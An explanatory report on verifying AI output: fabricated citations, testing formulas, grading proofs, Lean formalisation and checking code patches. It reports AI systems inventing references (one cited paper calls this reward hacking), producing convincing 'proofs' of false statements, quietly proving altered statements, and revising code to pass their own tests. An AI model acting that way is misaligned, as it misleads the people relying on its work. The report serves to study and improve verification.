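Some of the best-known figures on invented references are out of date. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, the models rarely made up a citation.

Topaz and colleagues got much worse results from slightly older models without web search. The five models they tested that first came out in 2026 invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of the 26 models, at 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. The test was hard because the models had to supply a reference for a specific passage, and 50 of the 69 passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, so a suitable paper may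 not exist for some of them.

Lack of knowledge may not be the only reason models invent citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that training on human preferences contributes too, because an invented citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check it. If so, models might keep inventing some references even as they learn more of the literature, unless developers check citations during training.

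### Two failures to check

In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. 李 and 梅 report that its two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Identifiers are the most reliable part of a reference, but the authors gave them to a system that can write a plausible reference without looking anything up. Ordinary reference software would have copied the details from PubMed. Comparing each finished reference with the PubMed record for its number would have exposed the fakes. The authors had also made one of the figures with generative AI, which broke the journal's rules.

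Lawyers have made a similar mistake with court cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, a lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited several decisions invented by ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. Searching any legal database would have been a better check, because the result wouldn't have depended on the system that invented the case. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 New York Times report that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large and well-known American law firm, had attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

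### What journals and courts require

Authors are responsible for their references at every serious journal, but publishers differ in how much they check. According to 李 and 梅, the Science journals use automated tools and had not found a fake reference in any paper they had published, while the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA also have tools for verifying citations. PLOS was still exploring options. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with suspect references to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect or if the suspect ones seriously damage its integrity.

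These are the publishers' own accounts, and no independent test shows how much their tools catch. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates of invented references in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between. Either careful checking or more careful authors might explain the low rate in the top tenth.

Editors also disagree about what to do when they find a fake reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, want journals to retract every paper that has one, partly to make authors more careful. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fake references are central to its conclusions, and correct it otherwise. A correction is proportionate when one incidental reference is wrong, but editors should still check the rest of the paper, because the two papers with the most fakes in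 İlter's sample also had many other faulty references.

Rules may do little to change authors' habits. The librarian Aaron Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied and pasted BibTeX entries (references in a format that software can read) without checking them.

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it cites. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose any use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. Invented cases still appear in filings, though nobody knows how many there would be without these rules.

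In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier versions. Newer models also put more citations into each document, so courts have more to check even when the error rate stays the same. The researchers want to automate this check. An automatic search could find most of the invented cases before a judge reads the filing, but it would not catch a lawyer's misdescription of a real case.

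## Checking formulas and proofs

A reviewer can look up a reference, but the usual way to test a formula is to put numbers into it. Several such tests take only a minute or two, and each catches some errors and misses others. The office manager's sample-size formula is a useful one to try them on:

n = 7.849 × p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numerator lacks the term + p₂(1 − p₂), so the formula gives 3,729 records per group instead of 6,743.

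### Quick tests

In physics or engineering, the first thing to check is the units. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, and so must any terms added together. A formula that gives distance as speed divided by time fails this check. The check misses the error in the manager's formula, because neither the proportions nor the missing term has units.

Another test is to push an input to an extreme. As p₂ approaches p₁, the difference becomes harder to detect, so n should grow without limit. It does in the manager's formula, as it would in any formula with the right denominator.

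Testing special values works better here. If p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 5%, the manager's formula gives n = 0. A trial with no records can't detect a difference, so the formula must be wrong. But if p₂ is 0 and p₁ is 5%, the missing term is also zero, and the right and wrong formulas both give 150 records. Reviewers like to try 0 and 1 because the arithmetic is easy, but those values are also the most likely to make a faulty term disappear.

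It also helps to check symmetry. A two-sided test with equal groups treats the groups alike, so swapping p₁ and p₂ should leave n unchanged. In the manager's formula, the swap lowers n from 3,729 to 3,015. This check can't reveal an error that affects both groups equally. For example, if the manager had wanted 90% power, the constant should have been 10.507, but an otherwise correct formula with 7.849 would still pass.

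A reviewer can test a claim that two expressions are equal by putting the same random numbers into both. Suppose someone simplifies the correct numerator to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. When p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 4%, the correct numerator is 0.08590 and the simplified one is 0.08595, which changes the answer by four records. At 90% and 10%, they are 0.18 and 0.50. The test values should come from the whole range where the formula is supposed to hold, because the error may be obvious in only part of it.

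If two polynomials agree at even one randomly chosen number, that is strong evidence that they are the same. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at ten values at most, so a test at a random whole number between one and a million has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the difference. This guarantee doesn't extend to other expressions. For example, √(x²) equals x for every positive number, so a test that uses only positive numbers won't reveal that they differ for negative ones.

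Computer algebra software can check whether two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. It can also help derive a formula from scratch. The variance of the difference between the two observed error rates is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.80 standard errors (1.960 for the significance level plus 0.842 for the power). Solving for n gives the correct formula, with both variance terms and the constant 7.849, which is (1.960 + 0.842)². If the reviewer enters the wrong variance, the software will still return a formula, but it will be wrong.

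### Simulating the trial

A reviewer can use a simulation to check the sample-size formula without knowing the correct one. A short program creates two groups of 3,729 imaginary records, giving each record a 5% chance of containing an error in one group and a 4% chance in the other. It then runs the significance test and notes whether the test finds a difference. Over thousands of repetitions, the test detects the improvement about 55% of the time, although the plan called for 80%. With 6,743 records per group, it detects the improvement about 80% of the time.

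Ten thousand repetitions measure the power to within about one percentage point. Even a hundred measure it to within ten, which is enough to tell 55% from 80%. Random variation would hide an error of one or two per cent in the sample size.

The more serious weakness is that a simulation usually makes the same assumptions as the formula. Suppose each clerk handles 20 records, all in the same group, and some clerks are more careless than others. If the correlation between two records from the same clerk is 0.05, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many records, or about 13,150 per group. A simulation that treats every record as independent would still confirm the formula's figure of 6,743.

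| Test | The manager's formula | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Passes | Wrong constants, wrong signs, missing terms |
| p₂ close to p₁ | Passes | Anything wrong in the numerator |
| p₂ = 0 | Passes | Errors in terms that are zero there |
| p₁ = 0 | Fails: no records needed | Most wrong constants |
| Swap p₁ and p₂ | Fails: 3,729 becomes 3,015 | Errors that affect both groups equally |
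| Random numbers, compared with a trusted formula | Fails | Errors that both formulas share |
| Computer algebra, from the variance | Fails | A wrong starting equation |
| Simulation | Fails: 55% power | Wrong assumptions, very small errors |

### Test the statement before reading the proof

A proof is harder to test than a formula because there is often nothing to calculate. *Gödel Test* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to prove five easy conjectures and came close on three. Its wrong proofs of the other two looked plausible, even convincing, until someone checked them in detail.

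Sometimes the statement itself is false, and a reviewer who discovers this can skip the proof. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) turned problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into 501 plausible but false statements and asked eleven models to prove them. GPT-5, the best of the models, produced a "proof" 28.5% of the time, and 38.4% of the time when the original problem had asked for a proof. All eleven models are now old, and newer ones may do this less often.

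One of the original problems describes a class of polynomials and asks for a proof that each has a nonreal root (one that involves the square root of −1). The altered version asks for a proof that none of them does. A reader can refute the altered version by trying x² + 1, the simplest polynomial with nonreal roots, which meets all the problem's conditions.

A reviewer can also ask a model to disprove the statement. Qwen3-4B, a small model, "proved" 55.5% of the false statements but could disprove the vast majority of them when Petrov and colleagues asked it to. The reviewer should ask in a new conversation that doesn't mention the proof. A model that tends to comply with requests might also "disprove" a true statement, so the reviewer should ask for a specific counterexample and check it by calculation.

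### Grading step by step

The most thorough way to check a proof is to split it into steps and confirm that each one follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or a known theorem. If a step uses a theorem, the reviewer also has to confirm that the theorem's conditions hold. Steps introduced with "clearly" or "by a standard result" deserve extra attention, because a gap there is easy to miss. Reviewers can also note where the proof uses each assumption. If it never uses one, either the theorem holds without that assumption or the proof contains an error.

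A grader shouldn't stop at the first error in a proof. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read each proof to the end because AI proofs often contain a harmless error before a fatal one. The experts separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, such as notation mistakes, which a small correction would fix.

A grader who rejects a proof whenever any step looks doubtful will reject many correct proofs. If the grader wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, a correct 30-step proof has only a 55% chance of passing (0.98³⁰). Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) saw this problem in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, when they had AI models grade proofs one step at a time. The proofs that passed were more likely to be right, but so many correct ones failed that overall accuracy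 fell. The models did better when they judged the whole proof at once.

### Grading against a marking scheme

Competition graders usually work from a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists how many points each part of the argument earns. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print one for the polynomial problem described above, in its original form. It is worth seven points:

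- one for reducing the problem to its simplest case
- two for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- two for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- two for proving that such a polynomial can't have all its roots real and different.

If the last part is flawed, the proof can earn five points at most. A proof that only names the relevant theorems gets nothing.

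Marking schemes helped every AI grader that Ma and colleagues tested. Given only the problem and the proof, OpenAI's o3 gave scores that differed from human experts' by an average of 1.68 points. Adding a reference solution reduced the difference to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and both together to 0.96. With neither, o3's scores were especially generous for bad proofs, probably because it couldn't identify how much of a solution each contained.

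The experts used the same scheme, which may explain some of this improvement. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, it agreed with the experts less. A reviewer of new research has no scheme, and writing one requires knowing how the proof should go.

A marking scheme can also lead a grader to reward structure. Ma and colleagues built their best grader, ProofGrader, by giving o3 both aids and combining five runs. They examined 50 solutions on which several runs had differed from the human score by at least two points. ProofGrader sometimes gave credit to solutions that followed the scheme's outline or used impressive-looking techniques, even though their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. It was too harsh about as often as it was too generous, for example by deducting points twice for the same flaw.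 A grader can avoid rewarding structure alone by deciding whether the central claim is true before awarding points for anything else.

### How reliable human graders are

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of human verdicts on AI proofs. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks. Each judge saw the problem, the reference solution if there was one, and the proof, but not the name of the model that wrote it. They marked each proof right or wrong and explained why, and could decline proofs that were too convoluted or outside their expertise. After the first several hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible flaws in the proof, written by o4-mini, that did not include a verdict.

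Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently with probability p, 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², which gives p ≈ 5%. The real error rate is probably higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error also agree. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, an oversight that clearer instructions could not have prevented.

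People agree less when they award points. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), which had only eleven proof problems, agreement between pairs of human graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a benchmark compares an AI grader with a human score, that score may be a point or more away from another expert's.

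### AI graders in 2025

GPT-5 judged proofs from the Open Proof Corpus about as well as a person. It agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of a sample of 292 proofs, and on 90.8% when Dekoninck and colleagues took the majority verdict from five attempts.

Mahdavi and colleagues showed that a grader could score fairly well on this sample without understanding any mathematics. They wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and because the OpenAI models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. GPT-5's score doesn't rule out that it used such shortcuts, though this result doesn't show that it did.

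In a harder test, the same group then had GPT-5 check 48 proofs by a weaker model, GPT-OSS, 24 for each of two very difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Taking a majority vote of five attempts did not help, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution.

The accuracy is still 41 out of 48, or 85% (the paper gives 87.2%, apparently by mistake). But accuracy means little when correct proofs are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a hard problem are correct, and a grader accepts 95% of the correct ones and 15% of the others. Only about one in nine accepted proofs will be right. Anyone who generates hundreds of attempts and keeps the ones the grader accepts has this problem.

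*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested models of roughly the same generation on university mathematics. Five models tried to prove 272 results, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the attempts. Seven AI judges then graded them too. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, the lowest share of any AI judge. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues call the best alignment. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed, and it failed 12.3% of those they passed. Its overall rate was close to the experts' partly because these two kinds of mistake offset each other.

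The experts took off marks for false premises, missing assumptions and proofs of something irrelevant, while the AI judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. In one exercise, models avoided the hard part by assuming that a graph was finite, which the problem did not say. In another, they left out the requirement that a graph be connected, without which the result doesn't hold. Both times, the models tried to prove a different statement from the one in the question, and a grader who only checks whether the steps follow from each other can miss this.

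Formatting may have had a small effect on the scores. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs with more mathematical typesetting slightly higher (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

### AI graders in 2026

The hardest recent test, from Kong and colleagues in July 2026, contains 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level results, with expert verdicts. The team deliberately kept proofs that a smaller AI model had graded inconsistently, so these error rates are higher than a reviewer would see on ordinary work.

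| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8's acceptance of a proof in this set was weak evidence that the proof was valid, but its rejections were usually right. GPT-5.5 caught many more of the invalid proofs but also rejected many more of the valid ones. Nearly all the valid proofs it rejected had only trivial faults, such as omitting a step that mathematicians normally omit.

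Graders also reject proofs for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its explanation matched the experts' closely enough in only 55.1% of cases. An author who gets a wrong explanation may change something that was correct and leave the real error in place.

Accepting a proof only if every grading attempt accepts it can catch errors that majority voting misses. If only two of eight attempts notice a fatal flaw, a majority vote accepts the proof, but a unanimity rule rejects it. Kong and colleagues applied this rule to a grader they had trained on expert verdicts. The share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The test used just 94 proofs, however, and unanimity can't help if every attempt misses the same flaw.

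In October 2026, Ospanov and colleagues published results on grading Olympiad solutions in which people had planted errors. Agreement between the two human experts was 0.76 on a scale that penalises large differences in score. No AI grader reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Many of the models were small or already dated, so these results are probably weak evidence about the best graders available that month.

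Two other benchmarks from 2026 are more encouraging, though the evidence is thin. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) grades proofs in theoretical computer science with Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model. The model is given the published proof and grades each new proof four times, and the proof passes if at least three attempts accept it. The grades agreed with experts' on more than 90% of 100 proofs. The paper describes those proofs as held out, but also describes tuning the grader's instructions on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs. If these are the same 100, the method may do worse on new proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) accepts a proof when two of three GPT-5.5 attempts accept it. One of its authors checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct, which is still consistent with up to 26% of accepted proofs being wrong.

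A cheaper grader can miss gaps in a proof. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 solutions on which GPT-5.4 and a setup using the cheaper GPT-OSS-120B disagreed. GPT-5.4 was right about 13 of them. In ten cases, the cheaper grader had accepted a solution that left out an important step, usually a solution whose approach could have worked if completed.

Results also depend on how strict the graders are meant to be. First Proof is a challenge in which mathematicians referee AI proofs of research-level problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the referees judged its system's answers to 6 of the 10 problems correct, or correct after minor revisions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took 16 proofs from the challenge's second round and counted 13 as flawed. The two sets of proofs may not match exactly, but much of the gap probably comes from whether small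 errors were counted. Before starting, a reviewer should decide whether small errors count, because an AI grader without instructions on this will apply its own standard.

Models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have appeared since these tests. They are much better at writing proofs, which should make them better at rejecting invalid ones. On 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both skills, models that wrote better proofs tended to reject more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). But they were hardly better at judging proofs overall (0.21), because some of the best proof writers rejected too many valid proofs.

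### What a proof checker does

A proof checker avoids most of these problems because it works on a formal proof instead of prose. In Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic and a short list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. An AI system can use any method to find the proof, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

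Formal proofs used to be impractical for most work. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models on university competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of them in ordinary prose, while the best model for writing formal proofs managed less than 19%. AI systems have since become far better at writing formal proofs, so it is now reasonable to ask for a Lean version of an important argument.

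People still have to check whether the formal statement says what the author meant. Suppose a company wants to prove that its checking tool never adds errors to a document. Someone expresses this as "the number of errors before, minus the number after, is never negative" and writes it in Lean:

`theorem no_harm (before after : ℕ) : 0 ≤ before - after := Nat.zero_le _`

The proof is correct, and Lean accepts it, because the symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem is therefore true of any two natural numbers, including the error counts from a tool that turns three errors into five. If the author replaces ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for all whole numbers including negative ones, the statement becomes false and cannot be proved.

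If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, it is true whatever it concludes, because nothing satisfies them all. This would be the case for a theorem about every number that is both greater than five and less than three. A reviewer can catch this by asking for at least one example that satisfies all the assumptions.

The risk is greater when an AI system translates an existing document into Lean, because it may correct the document's mistakes along the way. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this by giving translators invalid statements and then trying to prove both the translation and its negation. If the translation is provable, the mistake has disappeared. Goedel, a specialised translator, often corrected invalid statements without any warning. A reader told that the formal version passed would then believe that the original was right.

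One safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the document translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, then compare the translation with what the document claims. The translator also has to look up the definitions, since a familiar term such as "prime" or "continuous" may be defined in an unexpected way.

The axioms need checking too. In 2019 the mathematician Floris van Doorn presented a formal statement of a famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups. The slides, *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), include this line:

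`axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P`

The axiom states that any statement P is true. It let the project leave out proofs it didn't yet have, which was sensible because the aim was only to state the theorem. But anyone could also use the axiom to "prove" the classification in one word, or to prove that 0 equals 1. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and any others require an explanation.

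Lean also can't check claims about the world. It could confirm that the correct sample-size formula follows from the variance, but not that the tool will reduce errors to 4% or that the clerks' records are independent.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the "Enormous Theorem"

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

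According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof needs a lot of advanced mathematics, but the statement takes only a line or two of Lean and uses only whole numbers, powers and equality. Someone who knows Lean can check the statement in a few minutes. They don't have to check the definitions that appear only inside the proof. A wrong definition there could make the proof impossible to finish, but it couldn't make Lean's kernel accept a false conclusion.

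Details matter even in a statement this short. If it covered only exponents divisible by four, for example, it would still be true, but Fermat proved that case in the seventeenth century.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check in this respect. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the ones that don't break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers don't break down into factors. The theorem lists every finite simple group. A 2015 Scientific American article says that mathematicians call it the Enormous Theorem, and that the full human proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors. In November 2024, a participant in an online discussion among Lean users wrote that getting people to formalise such a long proof would be hopeless, but that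 AI might soon do a decent job (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

Less than two years later, on October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, had completed it in 24 days. The agents found errors, most of them minor, in published arguments that specialists had relied on for decades. Experts tend to fill small gaps in a proof without noticing them, but the proof checker's kernel can't, so the agents had to repair each gap before they could continue. The theorem still held, as results often do when their proofs contain mistakes.

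For this theorem, a reader has to check the list of groups as well as the sentence that contains it. The list includes several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, and each needs a formal definition. Van Doorn defined most of the sporadic groups by a presentation, which is a set of basic operations and the rules they obey.

Lean would catch some mistakes in those definitions. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a wrong rule replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the real group would be missing. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. The dangerous mistake is a definition that is too broad. In the extreme case, an entry that meant "any finite simple group" would make the theorem true but worthless, and it could be proved in one line.

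A reader can test for this by looking for proofs of familiar facts about each definition. For instance, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. If Lean accepts a proof that the group in the list has exactly that many, the definition can't also cover groups of other sizes.

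## Checking code

A reviewer can run a program, which is rarely possible with a proof. A program that runs and passes its tests therefore looks as if someone has checked it. But each test tries one input and shows little about the others. In the office manager's trial plan, a record counts as an error if its mismatch score is at or above 3, and the script applies this rule:

`is_error = mismatch_score > 3`

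Tests with scores of 1 and 5 pass because the written rule and the script give the same result for those scores. Adding more tests won't reveal the mismatch unless one of them uses a score of exactly 3.

### Testing the boundary

A wrong comparison shows up at the boundary where the answer should change, so a reviewer should test the boundary value and the nearest value on each side.

| Score | The written rule | The script |
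|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct record | Correct record |
| 3 | Error | Correct record |
| 4 | Error | Error |

The score of 3 exposes the fault. The expected answers have to come from the written rule, because a test that copies them from the script will pass no matter what the script does. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that tests copied from a faulty program can lock in the fault.

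It is best to write down the requirement before reading the code, including what should happen to unusual inputs. For example, the trial plan doesn't cover records with no score, so the manager has to decide how to count them.

Replacing `>` with `>=` fixes the script for whole-number scores, but it can still fail if the score is a sum of decimals. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so adding 0.3 ten times in a Python loop gives 2.9999999999999996. The script would then treat a record that should score 3 as correct. To find this error, a reviewer would have to ask how the script calculates the score.

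### One in five passing patches

Software benchmarks have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The problem counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may miss errors in a different fix.

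In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The larger count by Shen and colleagues, mentioned earlier, was 18.6% across 39 agents.

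One problem involved changing how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so Django has to convert a password stored as a number. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but not others. Only seven had boundary or off-by-one errors like the one in the manager's script, so boundary tests alone would miss most of these faults.

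Tests can also be too strict. Some of the new tests required details of the official fix that an equally good fix might not share. The team found such tests in 53 of the 500 problems and rewrote or removed them. OpenAI makes the same criticism of tests taken from open-source projects, because developers write them to confirm a specific change.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests and were written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches, and many of their rejections were for functional errors, not style. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. Half overestimates the share of patches that don't work, because maintainers also reject working code.

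### Random inputs

Sometimes a reviewer can't easily work out the right answer for each input but knows a rule that every answer must obey. A sorted list, for instance, must be in order and contain the same items as the original. In *property-based testing*, a program generates hundreds of random inputs and checks whether any of the outputs break the rule.

The fault has to break the rule for the test to catch it. If the manager's script counts the errors in a file, the counts for the two halves should add up to the count for the whole file. The faulty script passes this test because it makes the same mistake in both halves. The choice of inputs matters too. If a fault appears only when the input is exactly 3, random whole numbers from 0 to 10 will trigger it about once in eleven tries, but random decimals almost never will.

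Property-based tests built by an AI agent in *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) rejected 105 of 245 incorrect patches, or 43%. The tests are useful as an automatic check, but they missed more than half of the incorrect patches.

### A second implementation

Another way to check a program is to write it again from the requirement and run both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong or the requirement allows both answers.

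Wu and colleagues describe an audit called PatchDiff, which compared 877 passing patches with the developers' own fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. Running all of the projects' available tests had caught only 68 wrong patches and had not flagged 215 of the 260 suspicious ones. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A reviewer who finds a difference will therefore often need to ask whoever wrote the requirement whether the patch is wrong.

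The second version should come from someone who hasn't seen the first, and preferably from a different model. Otherwise both may contain the same misunderstanding. Tests can also share a misunderstanding with the code. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 229 of the patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of AI-written tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model used the AI-written tests to improve its code, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose from 22% to 25%. For GPT-4o, it rose from 33% to 36%. Both models are old, but there is still reason to keep some tests back, because passing a test is weaker evidence that code is right once a model has revised the code to pass it.

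### Altering the code to check the tests

A reviewer can check whether tests catch errors by putting a small fault into a working program and rerunning the tests, a method known as *mutation testing*. Suppose the manager has corrected the script to `>= 3` and the reviewer changes it back to `> 3`. Tests that use only scores of 1 and 5 still pass, because both rules give the same results for those scores. Adding a test with a score of 3 exposes the fault.

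Developers often measure *coverage* instead, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The manager's rule is one line, so any test gives it full coverage. Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their first set of new tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests to improve coverage raised this to 198, and adding tests designed to catch deliberately altered patches raised it to 251.

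Some alterations don't change what the code does. If scores are always whole numbers, `> 2` and `>= 3` mean the same thing, so no test should fail when one replaces the other. A person or an AI model has to recognise these cases.

Mutation testing is especially useful when an AI system has written the tests. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that even when AI-written tests run and pass, they are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people.

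Breaking a program on purpose also reveals whether the tests ran at all. If the tests still show as passing, either they are weak or something is wrong with the way they run. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the software that reads SWE-bench Verified's test logs changed the results for 79 patches. Shen and colleagues wrongly replaced three patches in their own study because their software overlooked failures that Django lists only at the end of its log.

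### Imported packages

Programs usually import packages of code that other people have published. AI systems sometimes invent a package, or a function that a real package doesn't have. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and found that researchers attribute a substantial share of the most common kinds of bug to these inventions.

If a program uses a package that doesn't exist, running the program will usually reveal the problem. The greater danger is that an attacker has published harmful code under a package name that models tend to invent. Installing such a package can run the attacker's code, so reviewers should first look up any unfamiliar package in the official registry. Harmful packages can be listed there too, so reviewers should also check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether it does what the program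 needs.

### Three AI reviewers and 90 patches

Even good tests leave gaps, so many teams also have an AI system review each patch. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well this works with Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed the same 90 AI-written patches for Django three times, at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers.

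All 90 patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, based mainly on the stronger tests from SWE-ABS. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review | Share of accepted patches that are right |
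|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 4.4 cents | 87.5% |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.5 cents | 90.9% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 12.0 cents | 91.2% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 2.3 cents | 87.8% |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 2.7 cents | 88.4% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 4.7 cents | 90.3% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.2 cents | 85.7% |
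| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.4 cents | 86.2% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 0.8 cents | 89.7% |

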